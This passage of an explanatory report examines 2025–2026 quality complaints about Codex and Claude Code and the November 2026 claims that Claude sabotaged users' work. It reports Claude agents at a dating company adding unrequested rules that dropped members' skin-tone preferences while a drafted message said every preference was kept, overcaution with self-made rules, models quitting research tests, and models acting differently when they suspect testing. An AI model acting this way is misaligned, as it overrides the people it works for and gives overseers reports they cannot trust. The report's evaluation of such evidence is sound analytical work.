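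One October finding, that the model retried tasks with longer and longer time limits in a few reported sessions, may have been related. OpenAI attributed this to how persistent it had made GPT-5-Codex, but a program that suddenly ran ten times slower would produce the same pattern. Nobody has published a check of whether those sessions came from affected computers.

### Whether the small faults explain the complaints

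OpenAI concluded that a combination of changes in behavior and smaller faults lay behind the complaints. Whether these add up to a noticeable decline depends mostly on compaction. The language fault could have lowered the overall success rate by at most 0.25 percentage points, even if it had ruined every session it affected. Compaction could have had a much larger effect, but OpenAI did not publish what share of sessions used it or how much accuracy was lost. The faults also affected some users more than others, so a programmer who worked in long sessions on the older hardware could have seen a clear decline while the average hardly changed.

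Changes in how people used Codex could also explain some of the complaints. The number of users was growing, so complaints would have increased even if the share of dissatisfied users had stayed the same. Users were connecting more outside tools to Codex, which had performed better with simpler setups in OpenAI's evaluations, so someone who kept adding tools could have gotten worse results without any change by OpenAI. Expectations may have risen too, as skeptics had suggested about GPT-4 in 2023. Users who had saved their tasks and settings from September could have tested these explanations by running the same work again.

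The search missed the fault Fitch discovered, so it may have missed others. That fault was severe for some users but did not affect the rest, so its discovery does not show that there was a single large cause to find. OpenAI turned the investigation into a permanent team responsible for how Codex performs in actual use, so it seems to have accepted that a week was not enough. It did not publish any figures on whether complaints fell after the October repairs.

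## Three product changes that weakened Claude Code, March and April 2026

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained much as Codex users had the previous autumn, but this time the company found definite causes. Anthropic traced the decline to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. It says it could immediately confirm that its API and the software that runs its models were unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the model weights had not changed, and Willison also concluded that the models were not to blame.

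| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Users' feedback |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Users' reports and a search of more than a week |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Prompt ablation with broader evaluations |

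Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but had trouble telling them from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither its employees' use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

### Less reasoning by default

Claude Code's effort setting controls how much reasoning Claude writes out before it answers or acts. More reasoning generally gives better results but takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set the default effort to high. For some users, the model then thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium.

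Anthropic's evaluations had shown that this change to medium effort made the model score slightly lower and run much faster on most tasks. The company accepted the lower scores but now calls this the wrong tradeoff. As with the serving faults of 2025, a small average loss could hide a much larger one for some users, such as programmers whose work needed the most reasoning.

Anthropic announced the new default in a Claude Code dialog box and later made the setting more prominent, but most users kept medium effort. Some may have been content with it, but others had missed the announcement. One wrote on Hacker News that he learned of the change only when the quality of the output "nosedived", and that he lost about a day of work as a result. On April 7, Anthropic restored high effort as the default.

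### How the caching fault erased the model's reasoning

The March 26 change was meant to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. A language model has to process the whole conversation each time it replies. To avoid repeating that work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of the conversation in a cache and reuse it for the next request. They delete the copy after a period of inactivity. In an extreme example reported by InfoQ, Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team, said that a user who paused for an hour with 900,000 tokens in a session would use up a considerable part of a usage limit on the next message alone.

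Anthropic decided to shorten sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. Claude Code would instruct the API to delete all but the latest block of the model's earlier reasoning. The cached copy was already gone by then, so it was a convenient time to remove text. Claude Code was supposed to send this instruction once and then let new reasoning accumulate, but a bug made it send the instruction with every request until the user closed the session.

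Suppose a programmer is using Claude to change how a billing program stores dates. Claude writes three blocks of reasoning, A, B and C, before an hour-long break. In C, it works out that the invoice code depends on the old date format and must stay as it is. Assume for simplicity that Claude writes one new block per turn after the break.

| Turn after the break | Earlier reasoning visible as designed | Earlier reasoning visible with the fault | New reasoning |
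|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | D: convert all dates in one shared function |
| 2 | C and D | D | E: update the reports |
| 3 | C, D and E | E | F |

The fault has no effect on the first turn. On the second, Claude still has the conversation and its own edits, but it no longer has the reason for leaving the invoice code alone, and it may change that code. By the third turn, it has also lost its reason for putting the conversion in one function and may write a second one. Users reported forgetfulness and repetition like this, along with odd tool choices. A message sent while Claude was using a tool started a new turn, so Claude lost even the reasoning from the turn it was working on.

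The same fault made users reach their usage limits sooner. The servers can reuse a cached copy only up to the point where a new request differs from it, and deleting a block of reasoning changed the text each time. Suppose a session contains 100,000 tokens and a cached token counts a tenth as much toward the limit as a new one. As designed, the three turns would count as about 120,000 new tokens, because only the first would have to process everything. If the fault forced the servers to start again on every turn, they would count as 300,000. Over ten turns, the totals would be 190,000 and a million. The higher figures are the worst case, since the servers might still have been able to reuse the text before the deleted block.

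Anthropic writes that it believes the fault explains the reports of limits running out early, so this part of the diagnosis is an inference. Another possible cause is an update in early April, described in Brunelle's *The Claude Coding Vibes Are Getting Worse*, that cut the lifetime of cached text from an hour to five minutes. In a reply Brunelle quotes, Anthropic denied that this was a regression and argued that it lowered the total cost for users, but someone who often paused for ten minutes could still have paid more.

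### Why tests and staff missed it

The faulty code passed human and automated review, unit tests, end-to-end tests (which run the whole product as a user would) and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic calls the fault a corner case because it arose only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Ordinary tests don't include such a pause. A test that simulated one would have had to continue for at least two turns after the pause to catch the fault, because the first turn was correct.

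The corner case was routine for some users. Willison had 11 open sessions that he had left for an hour or more, even after closing dozens of others, and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. Anthropic has not published what share of sessions the fault affected.

Two unrelated changes also hid the fault from the engineers. One was an internal experiment with how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the fault in most command-line sessions, so the engineers did not see it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

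During the investigation, Anthropic ran its AI code reviewer on the code changes that had introduced the bug, using two different models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was given the other repositories it needed for context, but Opus 4.6 did not find it. The additional code probably mattered because the bug involved how Claude Code, the API and the model's reasoning worked together. Someone reading only the change to Claude Code might not have known what the API would do with the repeated instruction.

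The result is promising but covers a single bug, and Anthropic already knew which changes to examine. In daily use, a reviewer reads mostly sound code, so its usefulness also depends on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose 5 in 1,000 changes contain a serious fault, and the reviewer flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 changes, it would flag four faulty ones and about 50 sound ones, and engineers might start to ignore it. Anthropic did not report a false-alarm rate or how many times it ran each model, but it is giving its reviewer access to more repositories.

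### Length limits and the 3 percent drop

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, writes more than its predecessor. Anthropic notes that this helps the model with hard problems but uses more tokens. To shorten the model's output, the company added two limits to Claude Code's system prompt: at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more detail. The company had tested internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran.

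While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran ablations on the prompt, as xAI had done with Grok's, and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Unlike xAI, Anthropic published the size of the effect. It removed the limits on April 20, four days after adding them.

Anthropic does not say whether the drop was 3 percentage points or 3 percent of the earlier score, how many tasks the evaluation contained, or how many other evaluations showed no change. If there were many other evaluations, one score could have dropped by chance. A drop in the same evaluation for two models is less likely to be chance, though quirks of the evaluation could affect both models. Reliably detecting a three-point drop can take thousands of runs, as calculated for GPT-4, so the original evaluations may have been too small as well as too narrow.

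Anthropic also writes that the limits caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt. If so, testing the limits alone might not have revealed the problem. They were meant to make Opus 4.7 less wordy, but Claude Code applied them to older models too. Anthropic has since added guidance to its CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, so that changes meant for one model apply only to that model. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the prompt, and to release any change that might make Claude less capable more slowly.

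InfoQ reports that a Reddit user found that after April 20 the prompt still contained the instructions to be brief. He wrote a script to counteract five bad behaviors that he blamed on the prompt and on training. InfoQ treats the improvement he saw as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script changed several things at once, so one person's impression of it cannot show which of them mattered.

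### The session logs behind the AMD complaint

The most detailed evidence from users appeared three weeks before Anthropic's account. On April 2, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, opened an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". She posted it as stellaraccident, and according to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, readers identified her through a LinkedIn post that linked to the account. TechRadar reported that she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

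The analysis used sessions from her collaborator Ben Vanik. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the text, and Vanik published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Code had stored the 6,852 session files on Vanik's computer. They came from four programming projects and dated from January 30 to April 1. The analysis counted how often Claude read files before editing them, how often it reversed itself in its output ("oh wait", "actually") and how often Vanik interrupted it.

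| | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – Mar 23 | Mar 24 – Apr 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | not given |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | not given |
| Reversals per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 | 26.6 |
| Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The analysis estimated how much Claude had reasoned from the length of the signature, a string of characters that Claude Code stores with each block of reasoning. In 7,146 blocks whose text was visible, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the reasoning, so the analysis could also estimate the length of later blocks, whose text Anthropic had begun to hide from the transcripts in March. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 later that month and 560 in the first days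 of March. After March 12, it was about 600.

These numbers are much better evidence than an impression, but they do not fit Anthropic's explanation well. Most of the decline in reasoning and in reading came before March 4, when Anthropic made the first of its three changes, and the estimated reasoning did not fall further afterward. The caching fault overlaps with only the last week of the data, when interruptions were nearly twice as frequent as in the two weeks before. InfoQ writes that the symptoms in the audit "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, which is true of the kinds of symptom but mostly not of their dates.

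Cherny offered other explanations on April 6, in a reply that he also posted on Hacker News as bcherny. Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, with Opus 4.6 on February 9, and had lowered the default effort in early March. He also said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it analyzed the logs. That objection applies less to the estimates from signatures, which do not depend on the visible text.

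Adaptive thinking fits the February dates better than anything in Anthropic's later account. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that Cherny acknowledged a problem with it on Hacker News, saying that the model had done no reasoning on some turns in which it made things up. But Laurenzo replied that no combination of effort settings had helped, and Vanik wrote that his sessions had used maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If those settings were in place throughout, neither of Cherny's explanations would account for the decline.

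The audit also has weaknesses. During the same weeks, Vanik went from running one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project to running at least five, and sometimes more than ten, across ten projects. The percentages in the analysis imply only about 1,160 edits in the good period, compared with about 14,900 between March 8 and 23. The number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first and second weeks of the good period, so this measure can change greatly while the user is satisfied. Because Opus 4.6 was released in February, the first sessions in the baseline must have used an older model.

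One of the most quoted figures, 173 detections after March 8 and none before, is especially weak because the script that produced it may not have been running earlier. Vanik wrote the script in response to Claude's habits of trying to stop early, asking for unnecessary permission and denying responsibility for errors, and he added each phrase to it after an incident.

Vanik also claimed that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to server load. The evidence was that the median signature varied 2.6-fold between hours of the day before Anthropic hid the reasoning and 8.8-fold afterwards. The 8.8-fold figure depends on one hour with 13 samples. Without that hour and another with only 50 samples, the later range is also about 2.6-fold, so these data are no evidence that time of day had begun to matter more.

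Vanik could have distinguished between some of the explanations by repeating a few of his February tasks with an old and a new version of Claude Code. Without such a test, the logs show that his sessions had changed but not why. The cause is also unclear for complaints from people who used Claude through other programs. On Hacker News, one user reported similar problems in GitHub Copilot, and another found that Claude had deteriorated in pi, a coding agent that had barely changed. Anthropic's three changes could not have affected either product. Those users may have been responding to the model's ordinary weaknesses, or to something that Anthropic did not find.

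### The charge that Anthropic dismissed its users

By mid-April, users were trading anecdotes, benchmarks and prompts on X, GitHub and Reddit to work out what had changed (Axios, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users*, 2026). Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) reports that some felt "gaslit" by the company and had canceled their subscriptions. It also reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame.

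The charge is partly fair. Anthropic announced the lower default effort, and according to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson pointed out that the public list of updates included it. But VibeCodeHQ reports that when someone on Hacker News asked Cherny whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, he said he did not. The caching fault had been active for 11 days by then. He may well have answered honestly, since the engineers had not yet confirmed the cause. Anthropic had also already closed Laurenzo's issue, signaling to users that it considered the matter settled.

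Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened Claude Code to save it. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it denies deliberately degrading its models. Lower effort and shorter answers do save computing power, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ thought faster replies were a convenient excuse for cutting the cost of idle sessions. Anthropic gave both speed and cost as reasons for the caching change. The bug itself cannot have saved computing power, because it made the servers process more text.

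Some outside measurements reported in the press add little. Nolan cites the security company Veracode's finding that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is almost no evidence of a decline in Claude Code. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, told Forbes that his team had measured a 47 percent drop in the quality of Claude's code, which would be a much larger effect than any Anthropic reported. His team tracked defects, security problems and how often Claude completed its tasks, but the article does not explain how the team combined these into a single figure.

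### Daily benchmarks from outside the company

The company MarginLab began testing Claude Code daily before these faults occurred. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes the company as saying that it has no ties to the developers of leading models and that Anthropic's account of the 2025 serving faults prompted the project. Each day, MarginLab runs the latest public version of Claude Code on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. Because the tests use the product itself, they can in principle detect faults in the harness that a test of the API would miss.

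The tracker's main limitation is its small number of tasks. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the tracker's thresholds for a statistically significant change in pass rate as 13.8 points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for a week's 350 and 2.3 points for about a month's 1,400. The operator acknowledged that the daily results were not very useful and estimated that each day's run would cost $100 to $150 at API prices. A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended 300 tasks, run five or ten times a day.

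The tracker attracted attention early in 2026, when qwesr123, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, pointed to a statistically significant drop of about 4 percent over the past month. In reply, a member of the Claude Code team disclosed a fault in the harness that Anthropic had introduced on January 26 and rolled back on January 28. Most of the monthly drop must have had another cause or been chance, because a fault that lasted two or three days would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by 40 to 60 points to lower the month's average by four. The team member also said that Anthropic had removed the fault as soon as it found it, so the tracker at most prompted the company to disclose it.

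The tracker gave no warning in the spring, as one would expect from its design. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a commentary on Laurenzo's complaint, notes that the tracker still showed a normal status at about the time she published her data.

The length limits lasted four days, during which the tracker ran 200 tasks. With that many tasks, a change had to reach about seven points to be significant, and the loss Anthropic measured was less than half that. If the tracker used the default setting, the lower default effort lasted long enough for it to detect a fall of more than about three points, so the average loss on these tasks was probably smaller. More tasks would not have revealed the caching fault unless the test left a session idle for an hour and then continued it for several turns.

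Brown built a similar tracker. *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots the daily pass rates of both products as candlesticks, the bars traders use for share prices. Each bar runs from the previous day's pass rate to the current day's, with a line showing the current day's 90 percent confidence interval. The intervals show the uncertainty, but the bars can make a random difference between two days look like a rise or a fall even when the product hasn't changed.

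## The November 2026 claims that Claude sabotaged users' work

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code users complained that the tool was forgetful. In late November, several developers made the more serious claim that Claude was deliberately sabotaging their work while reporting that all was well. Anthropic denied it. As of November 29, a few days into the dispute, most of the evidence consisted of posts by the accusers and replies by Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team.

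Pietro Schirano, chief executive of MagicPath, wrote on November 24 that Claude models "try to sabotage the work at every stage" when people use them for research. La Nación's *Programadores acusan a la IA Claude de “sabotear” su trabajo* reproduces the post, in which he also says he built a tool to send such work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Schirano has a contract with Anthropic.

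Three days later, the pixel artist Astropulse published a comparison, which Freedom Bunker describes. He had used Claude to help build a model that draws sprites, the small figures in video games. That model still produced broken sprites after 24,000 training steps, while a model built with Google's new Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Astropulse said Claude had ignored explicit instructions, slowed the training and given the model too few high-resolution examples. None of this had happened with an earlier, smaller model of his.

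The two runs differed in more than the choice of assistant. Arbus replied that the Neon session "was started on top of Claude", so Neon may have had Claude's code and mistakes to learn from. Steps are also a poor unit for comparing different programs, because each step can use any number of examples. For instance, 4,000 steps of 128 examples cover more examples (512,000) than 24,000 steps of 16 (384,000). A fairer test would start both assistants from the same files and instructions, repeat the work several times with each, and have the sprites judged by someone who doesn't know which assistant built which model. Even a clear win for Neon in that test wouldn't show that Claude did worse on purpose.

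### Keeper's record of a broken instruction

The most detailed evidence came from Keeper, a dating company that uses AI to match its members. Its founder, Jake Kozloski, had Neon search the company's code for sabotage by Anthropic's models. Neon reported that Claude had added rules to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had intentionally damaged a model that estimates IQ. Kozloski then published four redacted exhibits and a timeline. One of his engineers had compiled the timeline from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and code history, and Neon had summarized it.

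| Date (2026) | What happened, according to Keeper |
|---|---|
| October 15 | An engineer tells Claude to test every preference about looks that members list, including skin tone |
| October 20 | The machine-learning lead says to keep them all unless they hurt accuracy, and Claude agrees. Within two hours, one helper agent shelves ethnicity as a "protected trait" and another adds skin tone |
| October 22 | Claude shortens a Slack update for managers, which still says that ethnicity is out but no longer mentions skin tone. It tells the engineer that skin-tone preferences will stay. Hours later, a review agent says a human should decide, but the agent fixing the code deletes them |
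| November 19 | Claude drafts a message telling the lead that every preference is in. Eleven minutes later it notes that one in seven sampled members has no usable preferences about looks |
| November 20 | A different agent applies the rule to a new task |

Keeper says about 6.5 percent of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes also lost the preference for blue eyes. The record of the code change lists Claude Opus 5.5 as a co-author.

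Kozloski's critics mostly disputed whether Claude had hidden the change, not whether it had made it. Crémieux, one of two people Kozloski invited to check the logs, pointed out that Claude had told the engineer on October 22 that "the fix drops those preferences", and that one line in the summary for reviewers mentioned it. Kozloski answered that no human had read every line of the code. The company ships about a million lines a week. Others thought the engineers had ignored a request for permission, but Kozloski says that request was about a different question.

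The code in the exhibits contains a fixed list of protected fields, so a simple slip is unlikely, but the exhibits do not show why an agent made the list. Ethnicity is a protected characteristic in much anti-discrimination law, and a model trained on texts about fair hiring may have applied that idea to dating. The same rule discarded preferences for features that Keeper's model doesn't track, such as freckles, and this looks more like clumsy engineering than ideology.

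Once the label existed, later agents could enforce it without any motive of their own, because they could read it as an existing requirement, much as Grok read its own hostile replies in a thread. Suppose each agent has a 2 percent chance of adding a restriction that nobody requested, and later agents never remove one. After 50 agents have worked on the code, the chance of at least one such restriction is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. The code would then seem to follow a settled policy, even though any one agent was unlikely to have added a restriction.

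The charge about the IQ model is much weaker. Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code* reports that Kozloski had not released the logs for it but offered to show his evidence to independent researchers by screen share.

### What an audit or an apology can prove

Kozloski and another developer, Wappy, both gave Neon prompts that told it what to find. Kozloski said he had simply told it to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code. Wappy asked it to find where "opus has put up unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense" in 40 days of work on a program that runs AI models locally. Neon classed 142 of 413 code changes by Opus as "security theater".

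As with Anthropic's AI code reviewer, false alarms limit what such a report proves. If *S* means that the code contains sabotage and *R* that the auditor reports it, then

$$\frac{P(S\mid R)}{P(\text{not } S\mid R)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(R\mid S)}{P(R\mid \text{not } S)}$$

Suppose that one codebase in 100 contains sabotage, and that an auditor given a leading prompt reports sabotage in 90 percent of the sabotaged codebases and 60 percent of the others, where it mistakes ordinary bugs and cautious choices for sabotage. A report then raises the probability of sabotage from 1 percent to only 1.5 percent. If the auditor made false reports on 1 percent of the codebases without sabotage, a report would raise the probability to about 48 percent.

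None of the accusers published a rate of false reports for Neon. They could estimate one by giving Neon the same prompt with code written by people or by Neon itself, and telling it that Claude wrote the code. There is a hint of false reports in one audit, after which Youssof Al Toukhi, a mobile game developer, said that Claude had written 58 policies into his game. One of them treated a draft consultation paper as law and broke ad tracking for 60 percent of his beta players. But his own screenshot lists only about 40 of the 58 as coming from AI agents, and the rest as coming from teammates or from defaults that nobody had built.

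These audits can still detect faults. Neon led Keeper to a rule that its staff had missed for five weeks, and anyone with access to the code can confirm that the rule is there. The audit is much weaker as a diagnosis, because the code doesn't record a motive.

Claude's own explanations are no better as evidence. One user pressed it about Keeper's story until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," though it added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Claude was judging the user's account rather than recalling its own actions at Keeper. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a TechCrunch report, cites the software founder Drew Breunig as saying that a model almost always apologizes after a failed session, even if its decision was right. A tester could check this by showing the model logs of sound work and making the same accusation. If the model apologized as often as it did for faulty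 work, its apologies would not be evidence of a fault.

Models can also be wrong about their own abilities. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, never had internet access, but researchers at Anthropic found that it sometimes agreed to search GitHub and sometimes denied that it could, depending on the subject. A confession or denial of sabotage from Claude would therefore be weak evidence.

### What Anthropic had deliberately limited

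The suspicion had a precedent. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Fable was the public configuration and had extra safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, in which Anthropic announced measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests about frontier LLM development, such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure or AI chips. Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models could accelerate their own development.

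These safeguards were hidden from users, unlike Fable's safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's list of methods, which included changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (sets of numbers that shift a model's activations to change its answers), and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but the share could be much larger among requests about building language models. If those requests made up 0.3 percent of traffic, one in ten of them would have received a weakened answer.

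*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* objected that an AI researcher could never know whether the safeguard had affected a particular request. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologized. According to the list of changes in its revised system card, the safeguard now passes the request to an Opus model, and users see a notice when this happens. The original card was still online in November with no note of the change, and people shared screenshots of it as proof of the new accusations.

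Anthropic limited Fable 5.2, released on November 9, in another way. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that the company used training to reduce some abilities that could speed up AI development, and that its documentation says ordinary programming is unaffected. On launch day, Boero (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic* that the company had admitted to limiting certain capabilities.

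| Model | What Anthropic limited | Method | What users could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, first two days | Help with frontier LLM development | Hidden changes to the prompt, activations or weights | The system card disclosed the policy, but nothing marked affected answers |
| Fable 5, afterwards | The same | An Opus model answers instead | A notice appears |
| Fable 5.2 | Research abilities that could speed up AI development | Training | Anthropic disclosed the limit at launch |
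| Opus 5.5 | No such limit through training, according to Arbus | None | Not applicable |

If Arbus is right about Opus 5.5, neither the hidden safeguard nor the training of Fable 5.2 can explain Keeper's case. Keeper's rule appeared in October, four months after Anthropic withdrew the safeguard and almost three weeks before it released Fable 5.2. A dating company's model of attraction also has little to do with frontier LLM development.

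The trained limit could have affected AI research with Fable 5.2 after November 9. Because the limit is in the weights, a user would have trouble telling an answer it had weakened from an ordinary poor one. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) cites the new system card's finding that Mythos 5.2, which shares Fable's underlying model, quit without running an experiment in 63 percent of research tests. Quitting openly is not secret sabotage, and the figure alone doesn't show whether the limit made the model quit.

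### Three explanations and how to separate them

Arbus answered the accusations late on November 27, writing, "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He said that Claude sometimes makes mistakes, and attributed some of the reported behavior to "overcaution", in which it sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. Anthropic had seen this in its own work and in several models, including Opus 5.5. Arbus advised users to ask Claude to review and remove such rules.

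In his reply, he denies that Anthropic degraded Claude's work on purpose but comes close to conceding that Claude has a tendency to behave this way. A tendency that recurs across models and tasks probably comes from training, whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI, for example, unintentionally trained its models to talk about goblins.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect | Evidence that would support it |
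|---|---|---|
| Deliberate degradation by Anthropic | Worse work on subjects the company wants to restrict, beginning with a release or a change of safeguards | Server records of a hidden intervention, or better results from the same model without it |
| Disposition from training | The same unrequested rules in fresh sessions and for unrelated customers | Repeated runs in which sensitive subjects trigger the rules much more often than neutral ones |
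| Ordinary error | Failures scattered across subjects, with no common direction | Similar rates for sensitive and neutral subjects, and for other companies' models |

Keeper could test for a disposition by restoring its code from October 15 and giving Opus 5.5 the original instructions in many separate sessions. It would separately count how often the finished program dropped preferences about skin tone and about hair color. If the true rates were 30 and 2 percent, about two dozen sessions would probably be enough to show the difference, according to the formula used earlier for coding tasks. Running the same test on other companies' models would show whether the behavior was specific to Claude.

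Outsiders cannot rule out a hidden intervention so easily, because Anthropic holds the server records. Arbus asked Astropulse for his session IDs, which would presumably let Anthropic check which model had answered and whether a safeguard had intervened. Astropulse said on November 28 that he was "collecting a packet". Users would still have to trust Anthropic's findings. Breunig thinks the company has lost the trust of people who work at the frontier of AI, partly because of the limits on Fable 5.2.

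Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, asked Anthropic for third-party benchmarks or audits to show that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. There is no report in the coverage through November 29 that Anthropic or its accusers had published such an evaluation, or any evidence from the models' internals about the accusations.

Anthropic's researchers have described a related worst case in which Claude undermines the company's own safety work, for example by deliberately inserting bugs or designing flawed experiments. Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, and the research organization METR reviewed the assessment, but it concerned a much older model and did not cover customers' projects. Mowshowitz (2026) shows in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of the 5.2 models' system card, that Anthropic ran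 an automated behavioral audit and white-box tests, which examine a model's internals, on those models. Anthropic ran these tests before the accusations, and Keeper's code came from a different model, Opus 5.5.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new models more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test could pass an evaluation for sabotage and still cause problems for customers.

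Model internals might help researchers judge whether one message Claude drafted at Keeper was deceptive or whether Claude had lost track of its earlier work. The message, drafted on November 19, said that every preference was in, but soon afterwards Claude noted that many members had none left. Researchers would try to read from the activations whether the model represented the statement as false while writing it. They would need Keeper's full logs and access to the weights of Opus 5.5, which Anthropic does not publish.

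## Faults investigated through model internals

The clearest published case of a developer explaining a fault by examining a model's activations concerns Claude Opus 4.6. Before Anthropic released the model in February 2026, early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. Anthropic described this in the system card but did not name a cause. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) attributed the behavior to faulty training examples.

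### A Russian answer to an English message

In Anthropic's example, a user wrote in English at 3 a.m. while drinking vodka and feeling like dying, with their mother asleep in the next room. The early model replied in Russian. If the fault had reached the public, it could have harmed someone in that state by giving them an answer they could not read.

The word "vodka" might have made the model more likely to write Russian, so the researchers replaced it with "champagne". The model still answered in Russian, which means "vodka" was not necessary to cause the switch.

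The activations provide a second argument. The message begins "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka". A model like Claude computes the activations for each token from only that token and the ones before it, so its activations at "next" cannot depend on "vodka", which comes later. But when Anthropic applied a tool that turns activations into text, the output at "next" included "the text opens with Russian", and the output at "sitting" described the message as broken English, probably translated from Russian.

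Anthropic got a similar result from a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits an activation into a few features from a list that may contain millions. Many of the features in the list correspond to a recognizable concept. A feature for Russia, which makes the model more likely to write words such as "Moscow", also became active at the word "next".

The researchers then examined five conversations, one for each language, and counted mentions of various languages in the tool's output. The language of the eventual answer appeared long before the model wrote a word of it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the tool was not naming foreign languages at random.

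### How a natural language autoencoder works

The system card calls the tool an "activation oracle", but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it a natural language autoencoder. It starts as three copies of the model under study. The first copy stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token in its prompt and writes a short description of it. The third, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the original activation from the description alone.

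Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers cannot train the verbalizer on right answers. Instead, they score each description by how well the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the original activation, *h*, and those in the rebuilt version, *ĥ*. A real activation contains thousands of numbers, but an invented one with two, 0.8 and 0.6, is enough to show the calculation.

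| Invented description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A tired person writing at night | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.08 |
| A Russian speaker writing in English at night | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning rewards low error, so it makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the second. In the same step, the researchers adjust the reconstructor's weights so it rebuilds activations more accurately from the descriptions. They repeat this for activations from a large collection of text.

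They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

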